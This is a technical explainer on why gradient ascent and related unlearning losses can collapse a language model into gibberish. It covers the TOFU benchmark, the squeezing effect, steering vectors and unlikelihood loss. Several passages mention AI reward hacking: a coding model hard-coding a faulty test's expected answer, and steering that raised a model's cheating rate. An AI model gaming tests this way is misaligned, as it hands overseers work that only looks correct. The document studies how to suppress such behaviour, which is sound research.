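# Why training a model to make text less likely can end in gibberish, and which loss functions prevent it

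## Training a model or an added vector to avoid unwanted text

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers normally train a model by making good text more probable. Sometimes they instead need to make unwanted text less probable, because a finished model gives it a high probability.

The unwanted text may be something the model memorized. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual worries: a model might print a person's social security number, reproduce a Harry Potter novel, or help someone past an obstacle in building a biological weapon. It also cites the EU's GDPR and California's CCPA, privacy laws that let people request deletion of their data. A developer could comply exactly by retraining the model from scratch without that data, but this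 usually costs too much. In machine unlearning, a cheaper substitute, the developer trains the finished model a little further, hoping it will behave as if it had never seen the data. *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues) tests this on invented short novels, invented biographies with sensitive details, and real public biographies.

Training can also target a habit, such as reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. A coding model might do this by hard-coding the answer that a faulty test expects. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tried to stop a coding model from reward hacking.

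In either case, the developer collects examples of the unwanted text (the forget set) and, usually, examples on which behavior should stay the same (the retain set). The simplest training method, gradient ascent, makes the forget set less and less probable, but it often ruins the model's general ability. Zhang and colleagues call this failure catastrophic collapse.

### How a model scores a fixed text

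At each step the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probabilities add up to one, so whatever probability "all" loses, the other words gain. A training method that only penalizes "all" doesn't determine which of them gain it.

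A model writes text by picking a token, adding it to the prompt and repeating. To score an existing completion (the text that follows the prompt), the software instead adds the completion's own tokens, even where the model gives other tokens a higher probability. It first feeds in the prompt and looks up the probability of the completion's first token. It then feeds in the prompt plus that token and looks up the probability of the second, and so on to the end. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing.

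If the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, the whole completion has probability 0.09. Researchers usually work with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. Here it is 2.41, the sum of 0.69, 0.11 and 1.61 for the separate tokens. The NLL is zero when the probability is 1 and rises without limit as the probability approaches zero. Ordinary training lowers the NLL by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes a small change to each of the model's adjustable numbers in the direction that reduces the NLL.

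Training can raise an answer's NLL a lot by making just one token very unlikely. A ten-token answer in which every token has probability 0.9 has an NLL of about 1.05. Lowering one token's probability to 0.0001 raises the NLL to about 10.2, so the answer looks thoroughly suppressed even though the other nine tokens are as likely as before.

### Changing the weights, or adding a vector

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets. Full fine-tuning lets all of them move. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, freezes them and learns a small correction instead. For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$, the adapted model uses

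$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, meaning that $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, the correction holds 65,536. Hu and colleagues start $B$ at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, and the finished correction can go straight into the weights without slowing the model down.

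Despite its small size, a LoRA adapter can match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. It falls behind when the data exceed the adapter's capacity. It can also fall behind on small datasets if each training step averages over a large batch of examples, or if the adapter covers only the attention matrices, which are one part of the network's weights. Forget sets of a few hundred questions are far below the adapter's capacity. But an adapter large enough to learn the suppression is also large enough to damage the model, so using LoRA does not by itself protect the model.

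A steering vector leaves the weights alone. Inside the network, each token position carries a long list of numbers, the activations, which every layer reads and adds to. A steering vector is a list of the same length that the software adds to the activations at one layer while the model runs. Leaving out a constant term, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, write it as

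$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha w$$

where $h$ is the activations, $w$ the vector and $\alpha$ a factor that sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ steers away from whatever the vector promotes. Developers can take such a vector from activations they have recorded, or they can learn it. Meek and colleagues did the learning in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. They froze all of the weights, inserted a vector at layer 35, scored completions token by token as above, and let gradient descent adjust only the vector. The same loss function can therefore train either an adapter or a vector.

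An added vector is easy to remove, and with a few thousand adjustable numbers it is a much smaller change than most adapters. However, Meek and colleagues point out that plain addition shifts the activations at every token by the same amount, regardless of what they contain.

The strength of an added vector also needs care. *Breaking Bad* (2026) steered a model along a direction in its activations that tracks how badly a task is going. On one task, adding the vector raised the cheating rate from 41% to 75% at a strength of 0.125 and to 87% at 0.25. Steering the other way could lower cheating, but at −0.25 the runs that did not cheat kept submitting honest fixes until they hit the submission limit. Beyond 0.25 in either direction, steering began to impair the model.

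### Bounded losses, saturating losses and stopping points

A loss function gives training a single number to reduce. For suppression, that number has to fall as the unwanted text becomes less likely. Three easily confused properties determine what happens once the text is already unlikely.

A bounded loss has a lowest possible value. For example, if the loss is the probability $p$ of an unwanted token, it cannot go below zero, so training cannot lower it without limit.

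A saturating loss is one whose push on a token fades as the token's probability nears zero. "Push" here means how much the loss changes when the token's logit moves slightly. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, define the property formally. For every token of the answer, the size of the push must stay below some quantity $\rho(p)$ that shrinks to zero along with $p$:

$$\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\right| \le \rho(p), \qquad \rho(p) \to 0 \text{ as } p \to 0$$

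If the loss is $p$, the push is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001. This loss therefore saturates, and it is also bounded.

A loss can have one of the two properties without the other. The push from the loss $-\ln(1 + \text{NLL})$ falls to about a tenth when the NLL is 9 and a hundredth when it is 99, but the loss has no lower bound. UNDIAL, an unlearning method, has the opposite combination. It trains the model to match a flattened version of a teacher's probabilities, and its loss is lowest when the match is exact. If the unwanted token's probability falls far below the teacher's, however, the loss pulls it back up, and Yin and colleagues show that this pull does not fade.

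A stopping point is a level of suppression, set in advance, at which the loss's gradient becomes zero. The loss $p$ has none, since its gradient shrinks but never reaches zero. Meek and colleagues added one by setting a target loss for each completion. A completion contributed to training only while its loss was above the target. They applied the target to each completion separately to keep a subset of the examples from being "optimized into incoherence". A cutoff like this also bounds the loss from below, but someone has to choose the level.

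Saturation protects a model less than the formula suggests because of the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Zhang and colleagues, like many others, use AdamW, which rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients. If all the gradients shrink together, the weight changes don't necessarily shrink with them. Saturation mainly reduces the influence of tokens that training has already suppressed, relative to tokens it has not and to any part of the loss that protects the retain set.

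Methods should be judged by targeted suppression, which means making the unwanted text unlikely without changing the model's fluency or its answers to other prompts. A bounded loss, a saturating loss or a stopping point may help achieve this, but researchers still need tests on text outside the forget set to measure it.

### The TOFU benchmark

The best-known test of this kind for unlearning is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) expect deletion requests to come mostly from private people who appear rarely in the training data, such as someone mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. They built TOFU around invented authors, which let them control exactly how much a model had learned about each one.

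GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each, and Maini and colleagues fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's ROUGE-L recall, a measure of how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer, from 0.36 to 0.98. The task is then to remove what the model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions) and keep the rest. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), for example, tests what the model still knows with 400 questions about the remaining invented authors, 100 about real authors and 117 about world facts.

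The first score, model utility, covers those three groups and leaves out the forget set. For each group it uses the probability of the correct answer, the ROUGE-L recall, and a measure of whether the model gives true answers a higher probability than false ones. Maini and colleagues combine the nine numbers with a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if even one number is low. If eight of the numbers are 0.9 and one is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.31.

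Forget quality is harder to explain. It starts from the truth ratio, which Maini and colleagues compute for each question in the forget set:

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of five false answers}}{\text{probability of a paraphrased correct answer}}$$

The ratio divides the probability of false answers by the probability of a paraphrased correct answer, with both adjusted for answer length. For example, one question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The paraphrased correct answer names historical fiction, and a false one names romance. The ratio should be low for a model that has learned the fact, while the two answers should be closer to equally likely for a model that was not trained on text about Montenegro.

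Maini and colleagues then compare the unlearned model with a reference model that they fine-tuned only on the retain set. They apply a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to the two models' truth ratios. Forget quality is the test's p-value, which is roughly the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution, so higher is better. A Llama-2-7B trained on all 200 authors scored about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ on the 20 authors to be forgotten. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

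This design catches both too little and too much suppression, since a model that makes the true answer far too unlikely also differs from one that never learned it. But a p-value above 0.05 only means that the test failed to detect a difference, and a difference is harder to detect with 40 questions (2 authors) than with 400 (20 authors). Forget quality scores for the two sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

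Neither score is much use alone. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, which in a sense has forgotten well but is useless. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) chooses its settings by the harmonic mean of the final model's two scores.

The term "reference model" can mean different things. In TOFU's scoring, it means a model trained only on the retain set, which developers seldom have because producing it requires the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. In some loss functions, it means the model before unlearning began. TOFU also doesn't test whether a habit has been removed. Maini and colleagues deliberately exclude what they call behavior-level unlearning, so anyone suppressing reward hacking has to measure the rate of hacking and the model's other abilities separately.

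### A four-token example

To compare the losses, suppose a model is completing the sentence about Montenegro's genre and only four tokens are possible. The developer wants the model to avoid "Historical".

| Next token | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Historical (unwanted) | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Romance | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Fantasy | 0.08 | 0.264 |
| Poetry | 0.02 | 0.066 |

The combined probability of the three acceptable tokens rises from 0.30 to 0.99. Each grows by the same factor of 3.3, so "Romance" is still two and a half times as likely as "Fantasy". This is the ideal result at this position, equivalent to lowering the logit for "Historical" by about 5.4 and leaving the other three unchanged.

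Training could also have ended with "Historical", "Romance" and "Fantasy" at 0.01 each and "Poetry" at 0.97. The unwanted token would be just as unlikely as in the table, but the model would be almost certain of the answer it had previously rated least likely of the four. In a real vocabulary, with many thousands of tokens, the probability can just as easily shift to a word that makes no sense in the sentence.

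The table also covers only one position after one prompt. The same weights or steering vector affect the probabilities after every other prompt, and a loss computed only on Montenegro's genre doesn't limit how much those probabilities can change.

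## Gradient ascent on the TOFU authors

Gradient ascent raises the NLL of unwanted text instead of lowering it. For a token with probability $p$ the NLL is $-\ln p$, so raising it is the same as lowering

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \ln p$$

summed over the tokens of every unwanted answer. Zhang and colleagues give the usual reasoning: the model learned the forget set by going down the ordinary loss, so going back up should approximately undo the learning. But $\ln p$ has no lowest value, so the loss is unbounded. It doesn't saturate either, which takes a short calculation to see.

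### The push on each logit

For an unwanted token $y$, softmax gives $\ln p_y = z_y - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}}{\partial z_j} = -p_j \quad \text{for } j \neq y$$

Training moves each logit opposite to its derivative, so it lowers the unwanted token's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability.

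In the sentence about Carmen Montenegro's genre, "Historical" starts with a probability of 0.70, so the first step pushes its logit down with a gradient of size $1-p = 0.30$. It pushes up the logits of "Romance", "Fantasy" and "Poetry" with gradients of size 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. By the time the probability of "Historical" has fallen to 0.01, the downward gradient has grown to 0.99, so the push is strongest when the model has almost stopped predicting the word. Ordinary training has the same $1-p$ factor, but it raises the token's probability toward 1, so the gradient shrinks toward 0.

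Applying these forces directly to the four logits, with a learning rate of 1, gives the following probabilities:

| Step | Historical (unwanted) | Romance | Fantasy | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.91 | 0.064 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |

Ideal suppression would have left "Fantasy" with a probability of about 0.26 and "Romance" with about 0.66. Here the probability of "Fantasy" rises for a few steps, then falls below where it started, while that of "Romance" rises to nearly 1.

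The reversal happens because a token's probability rises only if its logit rises by more than the average logit does, where the average weights each token by its probability. For gradient ascent that average is

$$\sum_{j \neq y} p_j^2 - p_y(1 - p_y)$$

A word's probability rises only if the change in its logit exceeds a threshold, which depends on the current probabilities. At the start the threshold is −0.16, and all three alternatives gain probability. When "Historical" has a probability of 0.01 and the others are at their ideal values, the threshold is 0.50, so only "Romance", whose logit rises by 0.66, gains.

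The size of the push also explains why collapse can be sudden. A well-memorized token with a probability of 0.99 and a single competitor gets a push of only 0.01, so under the same rule it takes about 53 steps to fall to 0.5. It then takes only three or four more to fall to 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues use a linear classifier to show what a push that never fades does to weights. The classifier multiplies an input $x$ by a weight vector $\theta_l$ for each class $l$ to get that class's logit, then applies softmax. If the unwanted class already has a probability near zero, the gradient for its weights is

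$$(1 - p_l)\,x \approx x$$

Each step therefore subtracts about the same multiple of $x$ from $\theta_l$ and lowers the logit by about the same amount, however unlikely the class already is. The weights move away from their starting point at a constant speed, which Zhang and colleagues prove for a simple logistic regression. They expect any unlearning method to cause some divergence, since it aims to reverse earlier training, and they object mainly to the speed.

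### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the pattern in the table the squeezing effect. They found it while studying direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer much as gradient ascent does for unwanted text. In their runs, the rejected answers became less likely, as intended, but so did the preferred answers and every similar answer they tracked. The lost probability must therefore have gone to outputs they weren't tracking.

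For logistic regression, most of the probability taken from a suppressed output provably goes to whichever other output was already the most likely. More generally, likely outputs tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. This effect is stronger if the model was already confident, as pretrained models usually are, and stronger still if the suppressed token was already unlikely.

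A memorized forget set starts out likely, so the first steps of gradient ascent do little squeezing. The squeezing grows once the text has become unlikely and training keeps lowering its probability. Examples of reward hacking that a different model wrote may be unlikely from the start, in which case the squeezing begins at once.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces the effect to curvature. Ordinary training closes the gap between the model's probabilities and its target. Training the model to make text less likely widens the gap, fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. For softmax, these directions shift probability between two likely tokens, such as "Historical" and "Romance" around the third step of the table.

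The probability can go to something other than the runner-up. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied in *Unintentional Unalignment* cases where DPO makes the preferred answer less likely. They call this likelihood displacement, and consider it benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on one prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. The preferred and rejected answers were each a single token. The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the tokens that gained the most were versions of "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never"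 were among the tokens that gained the most. The same thing can happen with whole answers. DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Razin and colleagues explain this by looking at the network's last step, which computes each token's logit by comparing the final activations with a fixed vector for that token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the activations along the difference between the two words' vectors. Because the words are alike, the subtraction cancels much of what the vectors share, presumably including their negative meaning, and the remaining direction can point toward "Yes".

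Gradient ascent doesn't train the model toward a particular answer, but the same geometry applies. It moves the activations away from the vector for "Historical" and toward a weighted average of the alternatives' vectors. A token whose vector points away from that of "Historical" can gain probability even if it was never a plausible next word. The table omits this effect because its four logits move independently. In a real network, the squeezing effect and the geometry act together, so it is hard to predict which token will become most likely.

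### Why a steering vector keeps growing

A steering vector $v$ affects the logits at every position $t$. Write $J_t$ for the matrix of derivatives of those logits with respect to $v$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}}{\partial v} = \sum_t J_t^\top \left(e_{y_t} - p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ lists the model's probabilities at position $t$ and $e_{y_t}$ is a list with 1 for the unwanted token and 0 for all the others. The bracket contains the logit pushes from above. Its entry for the unwanted token approaches 1 as the token becomes unlikely, so the bracket never fades. The vector can stop growing only if the contributions from different positions cancel or if $J_t$ shrinks.

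In the simplest case, the software adds the vector $v$ just before the network's last matrix, whose rows are the fixed token vectors. $J_t$ is then the same matrix at every position of every prompt. Once "Romance" has nearly all the probability, $v$ grows at a constant speed in a constant direction, because each step adds the row for "Romance" minus the row for "Historical", times the learning rate.

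It also shifts the logits by the same amounts after all other prompts. Suppose the rows are at right angles and have length 1, so that the Montenegro logits move exactly as in the table. Take an unrelated sentence in which "Romance" starts with a probability of 0.001 and the other three words have almost none. The probability of "Romance" rises to about 0.01 after five steps, 0.56 after ten and above 0.99 after fifteen. Nearly all of this damage comes after "Historical" has dropped to 0.017.

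These figures come from a derivation in a simplified model, and no experiment has measured them. A vector added at a middle layer passes through many more layers, so its effect depends on the prompt. The network also rescales its activations before each layer, so lengthening an already long vector has less and less effect. But by then the vector is larger than the activations it is added to, and the prompt has little influence. A shrinking gradient doesn't reliably stop the vector from growing, because AdamW rescales its updates.

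Weight changes are a little more specific to the prompt. If gradient ascent changes the last matrix itself, a step on one prompt shifts the logits on another in proportion to the similarity of their final activations, measured by the dot product. Ren and Sutherland derive a general version in which the model itself determines the similarity measure. In their example with handwritten digits, training a network to recognize a 4 also raises the probability that it assigns to "4" for pictures of a 9, because the two look alike.

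In TOFU, the questions most similar to those about the forgotten authors are about the remaining authors, so damage from weight changes should appear there first. Weight changes should affect dissimilar prompts less, but plain vector addition doesn't protect them in this way. Whether gradient ascent trains the weights or an added vector, its gradient doesn't shrink as the text becomes less likely.

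### How the text breaks down

Zhang and colleagues report that after gradient ascent, models tend to repeat words or write gibberish with very little variety. Squeezing is a natural explanation for the repetition. If training has raised one token's logit after nearly every prompt, the model picks that token, adds it to the text, and then picks it again because its logit is still the highest. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may be why models repeat phrases after DPO.

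The gibberish probably has more to do with the ordinary words in the forget set. An answer about Montenegro contains "the", "is" and "in" as well as the author's genre, and gradient ascent pushes down the probability of all of them. Yin and colleagues found that about 44% of the distinct word pairs in the questions and answers about 20 forgotten authors also occur in the text about the remaining authors. The first steps barely affect these ordinary words, because the model is nearly certain of them and their gradients are tiny. As their probabilities fall, the gradients grow, and the model loses grammar that every other answer needs.

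The examples in a large forget set also interfere with one another. If one invented author writes historical fiction and another writes romance, suppressing "Historical" for one raises "Romance", and the next batch lowers "Romance" again. The probability then moves to another word, which may fit neither sentence.

### The TOFU experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, a chat model from Meta with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on all 200 invented authors for five epochs (passes through the data), then unlearned 2, 10 or 20 authors for ten epochs, in batches of 32 questions. For comparison, they trained a reference model for five epochs on only the authors that were not unlearned. For unlearning, they used the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate that rose to $10^{-5}$ during the first epoch and then declined steadily. Their curves average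 five random seeds.

The TOFU paper tests gradient ascent alone and in two combinations. One adds a retain loss, which is ordinary training on the remaining authors. The other adds a penalty on the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's predictions on the remaining authors and those of the original model.

With 2 authors to forget, there are only 40 questions, so ten epochs take about a dozen steps, and Zhang and colleagues scored the model after each step. Forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell drastically, both for gradient ascent alone and with the retain loss. With 10 and 20 authors, they scored the model after each epoch. Forget quality rose at first but never reached 0.05, then dropped to exponentially small values.

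Forget quality falls because the score also drops when suppression goes too far. The reference model still writes fluent answers about the forgotten authors, but gets the facts wrong. In the 10-author runs, gradient ascent alone also quickly took model utility to zero, while the model's predictions on questions about the real world moved rapidly away from the original model's. The answers then turned to gibberish.

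Gradient ascent doesn't always end in gibberish. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that models remained usable after gradient ascent on the 2-author task. Llama-2-7B's utility fell from 0.624 to 0.599, and two smaller models, OPT-2.7B and Phi-1.5B, lost about 0.03 and 0.01. Llama's ROUGE-L on the forget set fell from 0.99 to 0.48, not far above the 0.41 of a model never trained on those authors. However, Llama's forget quality was only 0.0068, which is too low, and the other two models barely passed 0.05. The models probably remained usable because the updates have little time to build up on such a small forget set.

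### Evidence from other models

Ramakrishna and colleagues trained OLMo-7B in a similar way, for ten epochs with the same learning rate and batch size, but used LUME's novels and biographies instead of TOFU's authors. Gradient ascent drove the model's scores to zero on both the text to be forgotten and the text to be kept. Of the four methods they tried, it also caused the largest drop on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They attributed this to the unbounded loss.

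Yin and colleagues left gradient ascent out of their comparison of fourteen methods because it diverges, and ran it only as a counterexample. Their plotted run started from a Llama model with 1 billion weights that had already been through another unlearning method, and trained on one example per step. Within about ten steps, the NLL of the retain set was in the hundreds. If that is a per-token average, as training logs usually record it, the model was doing far worse than a uniform guess over Llama 3's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens, which has an NLL of 11.8. An average in the hundreds means the model was nearly certain about wrong tokens, as expected from squeezing.

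At the scored checkpoint, model utility was 0.000 and the output was noise. ROUGE-L on the forget set was also 0.000, which would look like perfect forgetting to anyone who checked only that set. The test covered one starting model, and its single-example steps are harsher than the batches of 32 that Zhang and colleagues used.

In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) report when collapse happens. They used LoRA to make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, memorize biographies of 60 invented authors. Each biography contained a canary, a phrase unlikely to occur anywhere else. To test recall, they gave the model the first six tokens of the canary and checked whether the whole phrase appeared in the answer or in the reasoning. They also asked five short questions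 about each author.

After 100 steps of gradient ascent, the model still produced about 87% to 88% of the canaries in both its answers and its reasoning. After 400 steps it produced none and failed all 360 tests, and the results at 800 and 1,600 steps were the same. There are no results between 100 and 400 steps, so the collapse could have been gradual or abrupt. The $1-p$ push predicts a slow start followed by a rapid fall for memorized text.

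The reasoning text makes it less likely that zero recall means thorough forgetting. Li and colleagues apply the unlearning loss only to the answer, but gradient ascent also eliminated recall in the reasoning. After 1,600 steps of NPO, a gentler method, the model still reproduced 83% of the canaries in its reasoning. Some spillover would be welcome, because the reasoning repeats the same biography, but Li and colleagues interpret exact zeros on every test as catastrophic collapse and treat the gradient ascent runs as uninformative about what the model remembers. They checked general knowledge only for NPO, so they did not directly measure how much else gradient ascent destroyed.

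### What early stopping can and cannot repair

Because the damage builds up late, stopping early can work on a small task. On the 2-author task, Zhang and colleagues' model was at its best at the sixth step. The 10- and 20-author tasks had no good stopping point, because forget quality did not pass 0.05 at any epoch.

Knowing when to stop is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues report that the right stopping time varies greatly from case to case, with no pattern they could discern. They could see the peak because they had a reference model. Most developers don't have one and must rely on a substitute, such as the NLL of the forget set, which a single very unlikely token can inflate.

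A single stopping time also has to work for every example. Suppose half of the unwanted answers are already very unlikely while the other half have hardly changed. Stopping leaves the second half memorized, but continuing pushes hardest on the first half, which needs it least, because the force is close to 1 on those answers' tokens and close to 0 on well-memorized tokens.

### What a retain loss can and cannot repair

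A retain loss counteracts gradient ascent by pushing up the logits of retained tokens. The force on a retained token with probability $q$ is $1-q$. If the model knows the text well and $q$ is 0.99, that force is 0.01, compared with 0.99 on a suppressed token. The retain loss therefore strengthens only as the retained text becomes less likely, so it repairs damage more than it prevents it.

When Ramakrishna and colleagues combined gradient ascent with a retain loss in their LUME experiments, scores on the retain set dropped quickly and later began to rise again. They attribute the recovery to the model memorizing the retain set. Memorizing those documents does not restore the model's other abilities, and its MMLU score still fell considerably.

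Whether a retain loss can adequately offset gradient ascent depends on the model. Yin and colleagues tested the combination, called GradDiff, in their comparison of fourteen methods. Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights kept a good part of their utility. The 8-billion-weight model's utility was 0.001, against 0.07 to 0.15 for the other methods, and its ROUGE-L on questions about real authors and world facts was at most 0.09. Yin and colleagues point out that this loss doesn't guarantee a floor on the probability of the unwanted text. The push to lower that probability stays near full strength, so training can settle at an arbitrarily low value unless the retain loss counteracts it strongly enough.

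The retain set also has to resemble whatever the developer wants to protect, and Pang and colleagues argue that suitable data are often unavailable. They instead pair each unwanted example with several "normal" ones, such as the most similar questions about the remaining authors or a safe reply like "I don't know", and add these to the gradient ascent loss with adjustable weights. On the 2-author task, this raised OPT-2.7B's forget quality from 0.054 to as much as 0.40 but gave slightly lower utility than plain gradient ascent. On Llama-2-7B, the best setting added less than 0.01 to utility, and no setting improved on plain gradient ascent's forget quality of 0.0068.

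## Unlikelihood loss, from repeated words to a steering vector against reward hacking

Unlikelihood loss has the same aim as gradient ascent, but measures progress by the probability of everything except the unwanted token. If that token has probability $p$, the model produces some other token with probability $1-p$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\ln(1-p)$$

summed over the tokens of the unwanted text. It is 1.20 when $p$ is 0.70 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01. It can't go below zero, so it is a bounded loss. It has no upper limit, though. It is 4.6 when $p$ is 0.99 and 9.2 when $p$ is 0.9999, and it keeps growing as $p$ approaches 1.

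### The same path at a different speed

For the unwanted token $y$ and any other token $j$, softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}}{\partial z_y} = p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}}{\partial z_j} = -p_y\,\frac{p_j}{1-p_y}$$

The push on the unwanted token's logit equals the token's probability, so the loss saturates as the token becomes unlikely. In the sentence about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the push on "Historical" starts at 0.70 and falls to 0.01 when the word's probability reaches 0.01. Gradient ascent would still push with 0.99 at that point. Unlikelihood loss also pushes the other tokens' logits up by the same total amount, split in proportion to their probabilities. At the first step, "Romance" gets 0.47, "Fantasy" 0.19 and "Poetry" 0.05.

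These derivatives are the ones for gradient ascent multiplied by $p_y/(1-p_y)$. The multiplier is the same for every logit, so at a single position the two losses move the logits in the same direction but at different speeds. Unlikelihood loss is faster while the unwanted token has more than half of the probability, and slower afterwards. Starting with the memorized token at 0.99, gradient ascent needed about 53 steps to bring it down to 0.5. Unlikelihood loss gets it below 0.5 in three steps and then takes about 50 more to reach 0.01.

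Applying the unlikelihood pushes directly to the four logits, with a learning rate of 1 as before, gives:

| Step | Historical (unwanted) | Romance | Fantasy | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.83 | 0.097 | 0.017 |
| 55 | 0.010 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.008 |

Unlikelihood loss leaves "Romance" at a probability of 0.93 and "Fantasy" at 0.05, while the ideal is 0.66 and 0.26. Gradient ascent has them at about the same values when "Historical" reaches 0.01, so unlikelihood loss doesn't prevent the squeezing effect. It does limit how far the squeezing goes. After 150 steps "Historical" is still at about 0.004, whereas gradient ascent brings it to one in a million by the tenth step.

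For an added vector, this slowdown matters more than anything that happens at the one position. In the simplified model of the previous section, gradient ascent raised the probability of "Romance" in an unrelated sentence from 0.001 to above 0.99 in fifteen steps. With unlikelihood loss, the vector grows more and more slowly, and the probability reaches only about 0.013 after 55 steps and 0.02 after 150.

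Those numbers are for plain gradient steps. With Adam or AdamW, the vector can keep moving fairly quickly even after the gradient has shrunk.

Unlikelihood loss also pushes hardest on the tokens the model is nearly certain of, such as "the" and "is", or the second half of a name once it has written the first half. Gradient ascent barely affects these tokens at first. A token at probability 0.99 adds 4.6 to the unlikelihood loss, while "Historical" at 0.70 adds 1.2, so much of the early training lowers the probability of grammar and spelling that the model needs in other answers. A retain loss can restore these words more easily than it could under gradient ascent, because its push on a word grows toward 1 as the word's probability falls, while the unlikelihood push fades.

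### Origin in text that repeats itself

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced unlikelihood loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. The researchers trained a 16-layer network on Wikipedia articles with the standard likelihood loss, then had it continue passages by always picking the most likely next word. About 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

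At each position, they kept the ordinary loss on the correct next word and added unlikelihood loss on every earlier word of the passage except the correct one. Repeats fell to 28%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose slightly, from 25.6 to 26.9. Then they had the model write continuations and penalized the repeated sequences in them. About half of the updates did this, and the rest continued the earlier training on real text with both losses. After 1,500 updates in total, repeats were down to 6% and perplexity was 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred this model's continuations to the original model's in 41 of 50 comparisons.

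Training on real text continued throughout these experiments and raised the probability of the correct next word. The penalties on the model's own continuations included no such term, but about half of the updates still used real text. A forget set has no correct next word to train toward, so the repetition results are weak evidence about how unlikelihood loss would work for unlearning.

*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) criticizes unlikelihood loss for its effect on other tokens. The paper divides the vocabulary at each position into the correct token, the unwanted tokens and the irrelevant tokens, which make up nearly all of it. Unlikelihood loss raises the logits of the irrelevant tokens along with that of the correct one. A higher logit need not mean a higher probability. In the four-token table, "Poetry"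 loses more than half of its probability even though its logit rises slightly. But nothing in the loss favors a sensible replacement, so whichever token ranked second gains the most.

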